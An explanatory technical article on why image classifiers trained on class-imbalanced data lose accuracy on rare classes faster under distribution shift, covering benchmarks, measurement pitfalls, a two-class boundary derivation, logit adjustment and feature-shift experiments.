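# Why classifiers trained on imbalanced data lose accuracy on rare classes faster than common ones under distribution shift

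## Class imbalance, distribution shift and how a faster decline is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its training data rarely contain the same number of examples of every class, and the inputs it receives in use rarely look exactly like the training data. When both conditions hold, classes with few training examples (rare classes) often lose accuracy earlier and more steeply than classes with many (common classes).

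In *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes*, for example, Liu and Burghardt (2026) trained networks to recognise 48 kinds of North American animal in images from camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically. More than half of the 3.7 million images show domestic cows, and the imbalance stayed large after they capped every class at 100,000 images. The best network was right 99.40% of the time on held-out images from the same collection. They then tested it on a separate collection, ENA-Detection, which has more night scenes, blur and half-hidden animals. Its accuracy on the nine species common to both collections was 52.55%. Horses were a rare class in training, and the network misidentified all 63 photographs of them, labelling 28 as cow and 19 as red deer.

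The 99.40% overstates the network's accuracy, because camera traps take photos in bursts and near-identical frames can end up in both the training and the test images. The failures also didn't closely follow class size. Coyotes, also rare in training, still reached 87.79%, while wild boar, a common class, scored 0.05% on a third collection. The example shows that a network can fail badly on a rare class despite a high average, but not how much of the failure comes from the imbalance.

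### How a neural classifier decides

Most neural classifiers have two parts. A feature extractor, which is nearly all of the network, turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers called the feature vector, $f(x)$. A linear last layer has a list of weights $w_c$ for each class $c$ and gives that class a score, $w_c \cdot f(x)$, called its logit. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and Compensating for Feature Deviation in Imbalanced Deep Learning*, use this two-part split to ask whether errors on rare classes come from the features or from the last layer.

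The decision boundary between two classes $a$ and $b$ is the set of feature vectors where their logits are equal, so that $(w_a - w_b) \cdot f(x) = 0$. It is flat in feature space even if the matching boundary among images is very crooked. An example's margin is how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary, which equals the gap between the two logits divided by the length of $w_a - w_b$. Suppose a horse photograph has a logit of 4.0 for horse and 3.2 for cow, and that length is 2. The margin is then 0.4, and no shift that moves the feature vector by less than 0.4 can change the prediction from horse to cow.

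A class's accuracy under shift depends on how far its examples lie from the decision boundary and how far the shift moves their feature vectors towards it. For a rare class, training may leave the boundary too close to the examples. The shift may also move their feature vectors further than those of a common class, because the network had too few rare examples to learn which changes in an image do not matter.

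### Imbalanced training data and the usual remedies

The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest training class divided by the size of the smallest. The ratio is 500 in iNaturalist 2018, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species. Datasets like this, where a few classes hold most of the examples and many classes hold few, are called long-tailed.

Much of the research instead uses artificially imbalanced data. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, made the training set long-tailed and left the test set balanced. They deleted training images so that class $k$ kept $n_k = n_1 \mu^{k-1}$ of them. For ten classes and an imbalance ratio of 100, $\mu$ is $100^{-1/9}$, or about 0.60, so each class has about 60% as many images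 as the one before. The class sizes are 5,000, 2,997, 1,796, 1,077, 645, 387, 232, 139, 83 and 50.

Some classes are hard to recognise even with many training examples. With the artificially imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, a researcher can check for this by training a second network on the full, balanced set and comparing the two networks' accuracy on each class. This is an advantage over camera-trap data.

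Ordinary training draws examples at random, so each class influences the network in proportion to its size. Yuan (2026), in *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, calculated the effect in a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. At an imbalance ratio of 100, a batch of 128 training images holds on average 5.9 images of the largest class and 0.059 of the smallest, which is absent from about 94% of batches. Resampling counters this by showing rare examples more often. Reweighting keeps the random draws but multiplies the training loss on rare examples by a larger number. A related method, used in Liu and Burghardt's best network, subtracts an amount from the logit of the true class during training. The amount is larger for rarer classes, which pushes the network to fit them with a larger margin.

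These methods are limited because none of them adds new images. When Yuan sampled all classes equally, each of the five images in the smallest class came up about 22 times per pass through the data instead of once. Accuracy fell from 10.8% to 9.2% on the rare classes (20 training images or fewer) and from 66.7% to 57.7% on the common classes. Moving gradually from ordinary to equal sampling raised accuracy on the rare classes to 13.5%. Yuan attributes the failure of equal sampling to overfitting, in which the network memorises the few examples it has. Ye and colleagues argue that a network trained in the ordinary way already fits almost all of its rare training images, so giving them more weight may not help.

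Cui and colleagues proposed a gentler weighting. Since a new image of a class often resembles one already in the set, they count $n$ images as $(1-\beta^n)/(1-\beta)$ effective ones, where the researcher chooses $\beta$ below 1. With $\beta = 0.9$, 500 images count as 10 and 5 images as about 4.1, so the weights of the largest and smallest classes differ by a factor of 2.4 instead of 100. This setting worked best on CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 100, but it lowered the error rate only from 61.68% to 60.40%. On CIFAR-10, much stronger weighting worked best and lowered the error rate from 29.64% to 25.43%.

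### Kinds of shift and graded tests

A distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and its test data. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes label shift as a change in the class frequencies, $p(y)$, while the distribution of inputs within each class, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. In a conditional shift, $p(x \mid y)$ changes while $p(y)$ stays fixed.

Label shift alone does not change per-class accuracy, the share of one class's test examples that the classifier gets right. If a classifier is right on 90% of a common class and 40% of a rare one, its overall accuracy is 89.5% when 99 in 100 test inputs are common and 65% when half are, though its accuracy on each class is the same. Long-tailed CIFAR-10 with its balanced test set is a label shift of this kind, so low accuracy on its rare classes is not in itself a decline under shift. Apart from chance,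 accuracy on a single class falls only if the inputs within that class change. Moving to new camera sites usually changes both the mix of animals and their appearance.

Graded corruption tests isolate the change in appearance. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of damage, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of the same images with the same labels. CIFAR-10-C is a smaller counterpart. Both measure average performance under damage chosen without regard to the classifier. Adversarial tests measure worst-case performance by searching, within a fixed size limit, for the change to an image that most harms the performance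 of the particular classifier being tested. Raising that limit in steps gives another graded test.

Severity levels are an imperfect measure of shift. The steps from level 1 to 2 and from level 4 to 5 may differ in size, and the same fog may hide a white bird more than a red truck. Shifts defined statistically can also differ between classes. *TAFFY* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, sets the strength of its conditional shifts so that a standard measure of the distance between old and new data averages 0.1 across classes, which still allows one class to shift more than another. A rare class whose accuracy falls faster from level to level may simply have undergone a larger shift.

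### What "faster" can mean

Suppose accuracy on a common class falls from 90% on clean images to 70% at severity level 5, while accuracy on a rare class falls from 40% to 25%, each in equal steps. Which class declined faster depends on the measure.

| Measure | Common class | Rare class | Faster decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost per level | 4 | 3 | common |
| Share of original accuracy lost | 22% | 37.5% | rare |
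| Growth of the error rate | 10% to 30% (threefold) | 60% to 75% (1.25-fold) | common |
| First level below 30% accuracy | not reached | level 4 | rare |
| First level below 80% of original accuracy | level 5 | level 3 | rare |

The rows of the table are useful for different practical questions. Points lost are the extra mistakes per hundred inputs of that class. The share lost is the fraction of the class's original accuracy that is gone. A fixed threshold is useful when accuracy must stay above some minimum, but the result depends on the class's starting accuracy as well as its decline. The rare class in the table already fails a 50% threshold before any shift begins. Setting the threshold relative to each class's own starting accuracy avoids this problem.

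Absolute and relative losses also disagree in real results. *Focal-SAM* (2025) reports results for a large pretrained image model fine-tuned on a long-tailed version of ImageNet. From clean images to ImageNet-C, accuracy fell from 79.9% to 50.3% on common classes and from 51.0% to 26.1% on rare classes. Common classes lost more percentage points (29.6 against 24.9), but rare classes lost a larger share of their accuracy (49% against 37%). These figures average over all five severity levels, as published results often do, so they measure the total loss rather than how fast accuracy fell as severity increased. A rare class whose accuracy collapsed at level 1 and then held steady could have the same average as one whose accuracy fell gradually through level 5.

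Comparisons between whole models raise the same difficulty. Hendrycks and Dietterich scored each network by its total error on corrupted images and by the error that corruption added beyond its error on clean images. The newer ResNet networks had clearly lower total error than the older AlexNet, but most of that advantage was already present on clean images, and they seemed slightly less robust when scored by added error.

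### Classes that start low

A class with an accuracy of 15% can lose at most 15 points. This floor effect can make the weakest classes look the most robust. It is clear in zero-shot learning, an extreme form of imbalance in which a model has to recognise some classes without any training images of them, using descriptions such as "striped" or "has hooves". In *How Robust are Discriminatively Trained Zero-Shot Learning Models?*, Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2022) tested such models on seen and unseen classes together. On a set of animal photographs, their main model's initial accuracy was 78.8% on seen classes and 15.3% on unseen ones.

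In *A Deep Dive into Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (2020), Yucel and colleagues found that adversarial attacks reduced accuracy less on unseen classes than on seen ones. They call this a pseudo-robustness effect and attribute it to the weakness of the model. An attack pushes an image across the nearest decision boundary, and if the original prediction was wrong, the new one is sometimes right. These accidental corrections offset part of the loss. When they counted only predictions that had been correct before the attack, accuracy fell more on the unseen classes.

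Ordinary corruptions produced almost no such gains in overall accuracy. On the animal photographs, noise turned 75% of the correct predictions on unseen classes into errors, against 38% on seen classes. It also corrected 2% of the wrong predictions on unseen classes and 18% on seen classes. These rates imply that accuracy fell from 15% to roughly 6% on unseen classes and from 79% to roughly 53% on seen classes. Seen classes lost far more percentage points, but the share of their starting accuracy that they lost was about half that of unseen classes. On the study's scene photographs, where the model started at only 32.3% accuracy on seen classes, noise turned 81% of correct predictions into errors in both groups.

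Results from more recent attacks are mixed on which group is more fragile. In *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (2025), attacks of the same strength drove one model's accuracy on unseen classes to zero, while another model lost nearly all its accuracy on seen classes and kept 37.4% on the unseen animals. Counting how many originally correct predictions become wrong removes much of the floor effect, but not all of it, because the few correct predictions in a weak class may be correct only by a thin margin.

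### Overall accuracy and small test sets

Overall accuracy weights each class by its share of the test set, and in most collected data a rare class is rare there too. If the CIFAR-10 test images followed the long-tailed training proportions, the smallest class would make up 50 of every 12,406 images, and its complete collapse would lower overall accuracy by 0.4 points. On the balanced test set, the same collapse would lower it by up to 10 points. A drop that large is noticeable, but a loss of 10 points in every class would produce the same drop, so per-class accuracy is needed to distinguish the two.

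Per-class figures can be imprecise because rare classes often have few test images. For the horses, 0 correct out of 63 gives a 95% confidence interval (the range of true accuracies compatible with the result) of 0% to 5.7%, so the collapse is real. Intermediate results are far less certain. A score of 32 out of 63 is 51%, with an interval of roughly 38% to 63%. If the rare class in the table above had been tested on 63 clean images and 63 different corrupted ones, its 15-point fall would have an uncertainty of about 16 points either way, so its true accuracy could be unchanged. With 1,000 images in each test, as in CIFAR-10, the uncertainty shrinks to about 4 points. Testing the same images before and after corruption usually narrows it further.

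These calculations assume independent images, but photographs from the same camera are not independent. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) therefore resamples whole camera sites to compute its intervals. For an animal classifier that was right on 90.1% of 27,678 images, the interval ran from 89.4% to 90.8%, about twice as wide as it would be if the images were treated as independent. The 63 horses may likewise provide fewer than 63 independent tests.

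Results vary between training runs because they depend on which few images of a rare class are in the training set and on the random starting weights. Testing a single trained model cannot measure this variation, so Yuan trained every variant three times, using the same images and starting weights for all methods within each round. The gain on rare classes from gradual resampling ranged from 2.1 to 3.2 points across rounds, while the difference in overall accuracy changed sign.

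## Two overlapping classes: how a biased decision boundary makes rare-class accuracy fall first

A rare class can lose accuracy first even when the classifier is built from the exact distributions of both classes. The simplest example has one feature and two classes that differ only in how common they are. Poor features and overfitting are ruled out, so the difference in accuracy loss comes entirely from the position of the decision boundary.

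### Where the boundary falls

Suppose the feature $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean $-2$ in the common class and $+2$ in the rare class, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. There are 100 common inputs for every rare one. The classifier labels an input rare when $x$ exceeds a boundary $t$. Its accuracy is $\Phi(t+2)$ on the common class and $\Phi(2-t)$ on the rare class, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

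To make the fewest errors overall, the classifier should choose whichever class is more probable at each value of $x$. The density of the rare class divided by that of the common class is

$$\frac{e^{-(x-2)^2/2}}{e^{-(x+2)^2/2}} = e^{4x}.$$

Because common inputs are 100 times as frequent, the odds that an input at $x$ is rare are $e^{4x}/100$. These odds are even when $4x = \ln 100$, so the boundary is at $t = \ln(100)/4 \approx 1.15$. For means of $\pm\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and imbalance ratio $r$, the same steps give $t = \sigma^2 \ln r / (2\mu)$.

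The common mean is now 3.15 from the boundary and the rare mean only 0.85. Accuracy is 99.9% on the common class and 80.2% on the rare class. A boundary halfway between the means, at 0, would give 97.7% on both.

The biased boundary is still more accurate overall, misclassifying 0.28% of all inputs compared with 2.3% for the boundary at 0. When it labels an input rare, it is right 91% of the time, compared with 30% for the boundary at 0. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) reports a similar pattern in trained models, most of which found fewer of the rare examples as the imbalance ratio grew but were more often right when they labeled an input rare.

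### Weakening the signal

Now suppose the test inputs carry a weaker signal, as when fog makes horses and cows look more alike. Both means move towards 0 by the same amount, while the standard deviation and the boundary don't change.

| Class means in the test data | Common class, $t = 1.15$ | Rare class, $t = 1.15$ | Either class, $t = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 (no shift) | 99.9% | 80.2% | 97.7% |
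| ±1.5 | 99.6% | 63.6% | 93.3% |
| ±1 | 98.4% | 44.0% | 84.1% |
| ±0.5 | 95.1% | 25.7% | 69.1% |
| 0 (no signal) | 87.5% | 12.5% | 50.0% |

In the first step, accuracy falls by 16.6 percentage points on the rare class and 0.3 on the common class. By the time the means reach ±1, the classifier gets most rare inputs wrong, while its accuracy on common inputs has dropped by only 1.5 points. With the boundary at 0, the two classes would have equal accuracy at every signal strength, because the rare class is no harder to recognise than the common one.

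The rare class loses accuracy faster, dropping more percentage points at every step. Over the whole range it loses 84% of its original accuracy, compared with 12% for the common class. The ranking reverses if we compare relative increases in error rate, because the common class starts with almost no errors. In the first step, the common class's error rate rises about fivefold, from 0.08% to 0.40%, while the rare class's error rate less than doubles, from 19.8% to 36.4%.

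A larger imbalance ratio moves the boundary further, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio. When the means shrink from ±2 to ±1, rare-class accuracy falls from 92.3% to 66.4% at a ratio of 10, and from 60.8% to 23.4% at a ratio of 1,000. The loss at 1,000 is 37 points, barely more than the 36 points lost at 100, because accuracy that starts lower has less room to fall (the floor effect).

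### Why the rare class has more to lose at the boundary

The difference in the first step follows from how the classifier chose its boundary. Write $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ for the frequencies of the common and rare classes in training, and $p_c(x)$ and $p_r(x)$ for their densities, each of which adds up to 1 over its own class. At the error-minimising boundary the two classes are equally likely once their frequencies are counted:

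$$\pi_c \, p_c(t) = \pi_r \, p_r(t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{p_r(t)}{p_c(t)} = \frac{\pi_c}{\pi_r} = r.$$

At the boundary, the rare class's own density is therefore higher than the common class's by a factor equal to the imbalance ratio. In the example, the densities are 0.278 for the rare class and 0.00278 for the common class.

If every input moves a small distance $d$ towards the boundary, those that started within $d$ of it cross it. These are a fraction of about $d \, p_r(t)$ of the rare class and $d \, p_c(t)$ of the common class, so the rare class loses $r$ times as many points of accuracy as the common class.

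If 10,000 common inputs and 100 rare ones all move 0.1 towards the boundary, the classifier makes about three new mistakes in each class. Those mistakes lower accuracy by about 3 percentage points on the rare class, but only about 0.03 points on the common class.

The argument also applies to non-normal distributions and to multiple features, where the same ratio of densities holds at every point of the boundary. It requires that the classes overlap and that the boundary minimises overall error at the training frequencies. If neither class has examples near the boundary, a small movement does not reduce accuracy on either class.

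It also requires the movement to be small. In the example, when the means have shrunk to $\pm m$, the rare class is losing accuracy $100^{m/2}$ times as fast as the common class. This factor is 100 at the starting means of ±2, 32 at ±1.5, 10 at ±1 and 1 at 0, where no signal remains. A study that compared only moderate and severe damage would miss most of the difference. The same arithmetic applies to an adversarial attack that can push each input a fixed distance towards the boundary, because this has the same effect as weakening the signal.

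### Shifts that affect the classes differently

Other shifts do not move both classes equally towards the boundary. The next table shows two kinds, with $t$ still at 1.15. One increases the noise around the original means, and the other adds a constant to every input.

| Shift | Common class | Rare class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 80.2% |
| Standard deviation 2 | 94.2% | 66.4% |
| Standard deviation 4 | 78.5% | 58.4% |
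| Standard deviation without limit | approaches 50% | approaches 50% |
| All inputs move by +1 | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| All inputs move by −1 | almost 100% | 44.0% |

As noise grows, the rare class again loses accuracy first, initially about 27 times as fast as the common class rather than 100 times. The factor is smaller because noise moves an input in proportion to its distance from its class mean, and at the boundary that distance is 0.85 for rare inputs and 3.15 for common ones.

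By a standard deviation of 4, both classes have lost about 21 to 22 points of accuracy. Beyond that, the common class has lost more, because both accuracies approach 50% and the common class started higher. The rare class can't fall below 50% here, since its mean stays on the correct side of the boundary. So the size of the shift can determine which class appears more fragile. The rare class has lost far more accuracy than the common class at a standard deviation of 2, but less at 10.

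When every input shifts towards the rare side, accuracy rises by 16.6 points on the rare class and falls by 1.5 points on the common class. A brighter camera could cause this shift if the rare animal is the paler one. A shift in the other direction lowers accuracy only on the rare class.

Such a shift can open an accuracy gap between two classes even without imbalance, so a gap alone does not prove that imbalance caused it. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) analyses this shift for equally common classes with these same means and a boundary at 0. Its formula implies that moving all inputs by 1 raises the average error from 2.3% to 8.0%. Accuracy falls to 84.1% for one class and rises to 99.9% for the other, and which class loses accuracy depends only on the direction of the shift.

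Jhawar and Wang also study a repair that moves the boundary to the average of a batch of unlabelled test inputs. The repair helps once the shift is large enough to outweigh the sampling noise in that average. They prove that it does harm when the class frequencies have changed but the classes have not moved. The average is then closer to the more frequent class, whereas the boundary that minimises error is closer to the less frequent one. With 100 common inputs for every rare one, the average would be −1.96. A boundary there would cut accuracy on the common class to about 52%, even if the inputs had not shifted.

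### Logit adjustment

If the boundary is the only problem, moving it is the whole solution. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, start from the balanced error, which is the average of the per-class error rates and so counts every class equally. The best classifier by this measure ignores how frequent the classes are and picks the one under which the input is most likely. A network trained in the ordinary way has already built the frequencies into its logits. Logit adjustment removes them by subtracting the logarithm of each class's training frequency:

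$$\text{adjusted logit of class } y = \text{logit of class } y - \ln \pi_y.$$

In the example, the rare logit minus the common logit is $4x - \ln 100$. The training frequencies are 100/101 and 1/101, so the adjustment adds 0.01 to the common logit and 4.62 to the rare one. This cancels the $\ln 100$, so the difference becomes $4x$ and the boundary moves to $x = 0$. An input at $x = 0.5$ has a 7% chance of being rare under the training frequencies, and the adjustment changes its predicted class from common to rare. Accuracy on the rare class rises from 80.2% to 97.7%, while accuracy on the common class falls from 99.9% to 97.7%. Both accuracies then fall together as the signal weakens.

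Menon and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier on 10,000 simulated examples with two features, 5% of them from the rare class. They repeated the experiment 100 times. Logit adjustment came close to the lowest possible balanced error. Another common correction, dividing each class's weights by their length, increased the error because it multiplies the logits, while the bias from class frequency is a constant added to them.

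Reweighting the training loss by a factor of 100 would also move the boundary to 0 in the example, because the two classes would then count equally. Reweighting works there because the classes overlap, so no classifier can get every example right. Menon and colleagues, like Ye and colleagues, expect reweighting to have little effect when a model already fits its training data, but adjusting the logits after training still moves the boundary.

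The adjustment can also happen during training. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020) derived this version from Bayes' rule in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* and named it balanced softmax. The training loss adds $\ln \pi_y$ to each logit before computing probabilities, and the classifier omits the term when it makes predictions. Because the added term accounts for the class frequencies, the logits don't have to.

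### How much of the gap it removes in real networks

On real images, logit adjustment removes part of the gap. Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, applied it to a network trained on ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed version of ImageNet with an imbalance ratio of 256. Accuracy on the rare classes, those with fewer than 20 training images, rose from 8.8% to 28.2%. Accuracy on the common classes fell from 66.0% to 61.4%. As in the two-class example, the gain was large and the loss was small, but the two groups still differed by 33 points.

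The remaining gap may be partly due to too weak a correction. Subtracting exactly $\ln \pi_y$ is right only if the neural network's probabilities are accurate, and they often are not. Menon and colleagues therefore multiply the subtracted term by an adjustable strength. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, a strength of 1 lowered the balanced error from 27.2% to 22.6%, and the best strength lowered it to 19.1%. On most of the datasets Zhu and colleagues tested, balanced softmax also reached its highest average accuracy at a strength other than 1. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, a different strength raised accuracy on the rare classes from 71.4% to 81.9% but lowered it on the common classes from 92.4% to 87.5%.

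In *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (July 2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues looked for bias that remained in the last layer after balanced softmax. They trained whole networks with balanced softmax, then froze the feature extractor and retrained only the last layer, using batches that drew on all classes equally. Because the features stayed the same, any change in accuracy had to come from the decision boundaries.

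| Dataset | Common classes | Rare classes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ratio 100 | 88.8% → 87.3% | 64.3% → 70.2% | 75.7% → 77.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ratio 100 | 61.9% → 57.2% | 19.9% → 25.1% | 40.7% → 41.1% |
| ImageNet-LT | 63.6% → 54.5% | 38.2% → 45.1% | 51.0% → 49.4% |
| Places-LT (photographs of scenes) | 36.8% → 26.2% | 18.6% → 28.4% | 27.6% → 28.4% |

Rare-class accuracy rose in every training run on every dataset, with average gains of 5 to 10 points in these four cases. On CIFAR-10 overall accuracy rose too, which suggests that the original boundaries were in the wrong place. On ImageNet-LT the common classes lost 9.1 points while the rare classes gained only 6.9, and overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points. That test set is balanced, so overall accuracy measures what logit adjustment is meant to improve, and the drop shows that retraining had moved the boundaries too far.

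The two-class example suggests why. Terven and colleagues sampled all classes equally but kept the training frequencies in the loss, so their method corrects for the imbalance twice. In the example, retraining to the optimum would make the difference between the logits $4x + \ln 100$ and put the boundary at −1.15. The accuracies would swap, to 99.9% on the rare class and 80.2% on the common one. Ren and colleagues warned that combining balanced softmax with equal sampling over-favours rare classes. In practice the retraining is short and starts from a trained layer, so it stops well before the optimum. Terven and colleagues did not try a different loss in the second stage, so we cannot tell from their results whether the retraining corrected a leftover bias or overcorrected.

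A small gap after correction is therefore weak evidence that the cause is gone, because a strong enough correction can close any gap by lowering accuracy on common classes. On Places-LT, the retrained network reached only 28% accuracy on rare classes and 26% on common ones. All these results come from undamaged test images, so they do not measure a decline under shift.

Comparing training and test accuracy gives a better indication of how much of the gap between common and rare classes the boundary does not explain. Zhu and colleagues trained a network on Places-LT with a correction strength of 1.1. It correctly classified 84.2% of its training images from common classes and 82.7% of those from rare classes, but only 35.5% and 20.4% of new images. The boundaries suited both groups about equally well on the training images, so nearly all of the 15-point gap on new images came from accuracy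 falling further for rare classes than for common ones.

Logit adjustment cannot correct a gap of this kind, because its derivation assumes that each class looks the same in training and testing. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that this assumption can fail for rare classes, because a handful of images represents the rest of the class poorly and the feature vectors of new images stay widely spread. In the two-class example, the assumption held exactly before any shift, and a single constant removed the gap. If a gap remains after a correction tuned for the best average accuracy, something other than class frequency must be contributing to it, such as features that work less well on new images of rare classes or, in high-dimensional data, overfitting to the few rare examples.

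## Long-tailed CIFAR-10 when features are moved away from the training data

Neural networks usually fit their training images so well that few of those images lie near a decision boundary. The density argument for two overlapping classes then no longer applies directly, and moving the feature vectors a very short distance does not lower any class's accuracy. Accuracy starts to fall once the distance exceeds the smallest margins. In *Orthogonal Uncertainty Representation of Data Manifold for Robust Long-Tailed Learning*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured each class's accuracy as they moved the feature vectors of long-tailed CIFAR-10 training images further and further from their original positions. Accuracy fell "earlier and faster" on the rare classes than on the common ones.

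This experiment is the most direct evidence that accuracy falls faster on rare classes, because it measures every class at increasing degrees of shift and all the classes start with high accuracy. The shift is artificial, though, and how well the result applies to new images depends on how the features are moved.

### The data manifold

A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, one for each of the three colour values of its 1,024 pixels. Most points in that space look like television static. *The Geometry of Manifold Learning* (Novelli, Tron and colleagues, 2026) describes the manifold hypothesis as the loosely defined idea that meaningful data occupy only a small part of the space, which researchers call the data manifold. The manifold resembles a sheet of paper hanging in a room, where two numbers give a position on the sheet and a step at right angles to it leads off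 the paper.

Ma and colleagues wanted to move images away from the real data without changing their class. Moving an image along the data manifold can gradually turn a handwritten 5 into a 3, which makes the label 5 wrong. They argue that moving it at right angles to the manifold only adds noise. The idea comes from *Model-centric Data Manifold* (Grementieri and Fioresi, 2021), where digits moved this way soon became meaningless to people, but the network still classified them with high confidence.

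That network stayed confident partly because of how Grementieri and Fioresi chose their directions. They calculated which small changes to an image alter the network's output probabilities. With ten classes, at most nine independent directions do so at any image, and a small step in any other direction leaves the probabilities almost constant. Ma and colleagues chose their direction from the spread of the data instead, so the predictions may change along it.

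### How the features move

The main experiment moves feature vectors rather than images. After training a network, Ma and colleagues computed the feature vector $f_i$ of each of the $N$ training images and the average of all these vectors, $c$. They then looked for the direction in which the feature vectors vary least. This is the vector $U$ of length 1 that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big((f_i - c)\cdot U\big)^2.$$

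The solution comes from the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of features varies together. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a direction, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the data in that direction. $U$ is the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. Every feature vector then moves the same distance $L$ along it:

$$f_i' = f_i + L\,U.$$

Ma and colleagues gradually increased $L$ to 5% of the largest eigenvalue. When they moved images in the same way, people could hardly recognise them at 2%.

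Suppose a feature vector has two numbers, which vary independently with variances of 100 and 0.01. $U$ then points along the second number, which has a standard deviation of 0.1. $L$ goes up to 5, so the longest move takes each feature vector 50 standard deviations from where it began.

A distance defined as a percentage of an eigenvalue is hard to compare between networks, because an eigenvalue is a variance and has squared units. Doubling all of a network's features would quadruple its largest eigenvalue, which would make the move twice as long relative to the features. Comparisons between classes within one network are unaffected, because every class moves equally far.

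### Balanced and long-tailed training

Ma and colleagues first trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on two balanced datasets as controls: the full CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. Moving the features lowered overall accuracy by only 1.04 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.49 points on MNIST, and accuracy stayed high in every class.

They then trained ResNet-18 on long-tailed CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 200, so the largest class kept all 5,000 of its training images and the smallest kept 25. Before the features were moved, the network recognised training images from both common and rare classes with high accuracy. As $L$ grew, accuracy on the rare classes fell first and fastest, and the gaps between classes kept widening. Ma and colleagues plot one curve per class but do not give the per-class losses in numbers, so the results mainly show the order in which the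 classes lose accuracy.

Every class starts near 100% accuracy, so "faster" means almost the same thing whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of the original accuracy. No class starts so low that it has little accuracy to lose. The curve for the smallest class is coarse, however, because it is based on 25 images. Each image changes that class's accuracy by 4 points, compared with 0.02 points for an image in the largest class.

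The balanced controls may also have been tested over a shorter distance than the long-tailed networks. Ma and colleagues use a distance of 2% of the largest eigenvalue unless they state otherwise, and they state no other distance for the controls. The long-tailed curves go up to 5%. The controls tolerated some movement, but we can't tell from their small losses how they would have done at the distances where the rare classes failed.

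### The robustness imbalance factor

To summarise the differences between classes in one number, Ma and colleagues define a robustness imbalance factor (RIF). If $A_i$ is the accuracy on class $i$ before the move and $A_i'$ the accuracy afterwards, then

$$\text{RIF} = \max_i\,(A_i - A_i') - \min_i\,(A_i - A_i').$$

This is the largest loss of any class minus the smallest. It is 0 when all classes lose the same number of points, whether that number is 1 or 60.

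The RIF alone does not show which class lost the most accuracy. In the calculation with two overlapping classes, weakening the signal from ±2 to ±1.5 lowered accuracy by 16.6 points on the rare class and 0.3 on the common class, which gives a RIF of 16.3. Moving every input by +1 lowered accuracy on the common class by 1.5 points and raised it on the rare class by 16.6, which gives a higher RIF of 18.1. A high RIF is therefore evidence that rare classes are fragile only when read alongside the per-class curves, which Ma and colleagues provide for the network trained at a ratio of 200.

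The measure also depends only on the two most extreme classes. One of these is likely to be very small, so a few images can change the result by many points.

### A constant added to each logit

The last layer of a standard ResNet-18 is linear. If the moved features go straight into it, the new logit of class $c$ is

$$w_c \cdot (f + L\,U) = w_c \cdot f + L\,(w_c \cdot U).$$

The second term does not depend on the image, so the move adds one constant to the airplane logit of every image, another to every truck logit, and so on. Logit adjustment also adds a constant to each class's logit, but its constants are set to cancel the class frequencies. Here the constants depend on how the last layer's weights happen to align with $U$.

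The network's prediction for an image changes from class $a$ to class $b$ when $L\,(w_b - w_a)\cdot U$ exceeds the gap between the image's logits for the two classes. The order in which classes fail thus depends on the size of their margins and on their values of $w_c \cdot U$. At a large enough distance, the network assigns every image to the class with the highest $w_c \cdot U$, however well it learned the others.

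Suppose truck is a rare class and airplane is a common one. On truck images, the truck logit is 2 higher than the airplane logit, and on airplane images, the airplane logit is 6 higher than the truck logit. If each unit of $L$ in direction $U$ raises the airplane logit by 1 relative to the truck logit, truck images are misclassified as airplane once $L$ passes 2, while airplane images are always classified correctly. In direction $-U$, airplane images are misclassified as truck once $L$ passes 6, while truck images are always classified correctly.

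Both directions are equally valid because an eigenvector has no natural sign, and the sign a program returns is arbitrary. Ma and colleagues do not report a test with $-U$, so we cannot tell from their curves whether the rare classes lose accuracy faster because their margins are small or because an offset happened to favour the common classes. Moving the features both ways would help to distinguish these explanations. In the example, the class with smaller margins is still more fragile after both tests, because it fails at a distance of 2 and the other at 6.

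Training on imbalanced data might also make one sign of $U$ systematically worse for rare classes. If all the feature vectors have nearly the same component $m$ along $U$, the last layer receives $m$ as a nearly constant input, and its weights on that input act as a bias for each class. Early in training, when the network gives every class a similar probability, each step raises this bias for common classes and lowers it for rare ones. Moving the features further in the direction of $m$ would strengthen the bias, and moving them the other way would weaken it. Balanced data would create little such bias, which fits the small losses in the controls. This explanation requires $m$ to be well above zero and does not account for changes in the features during training. It could be tested by shifting the features along $-U$, which should make rare classes lose less accuracy than common ones.

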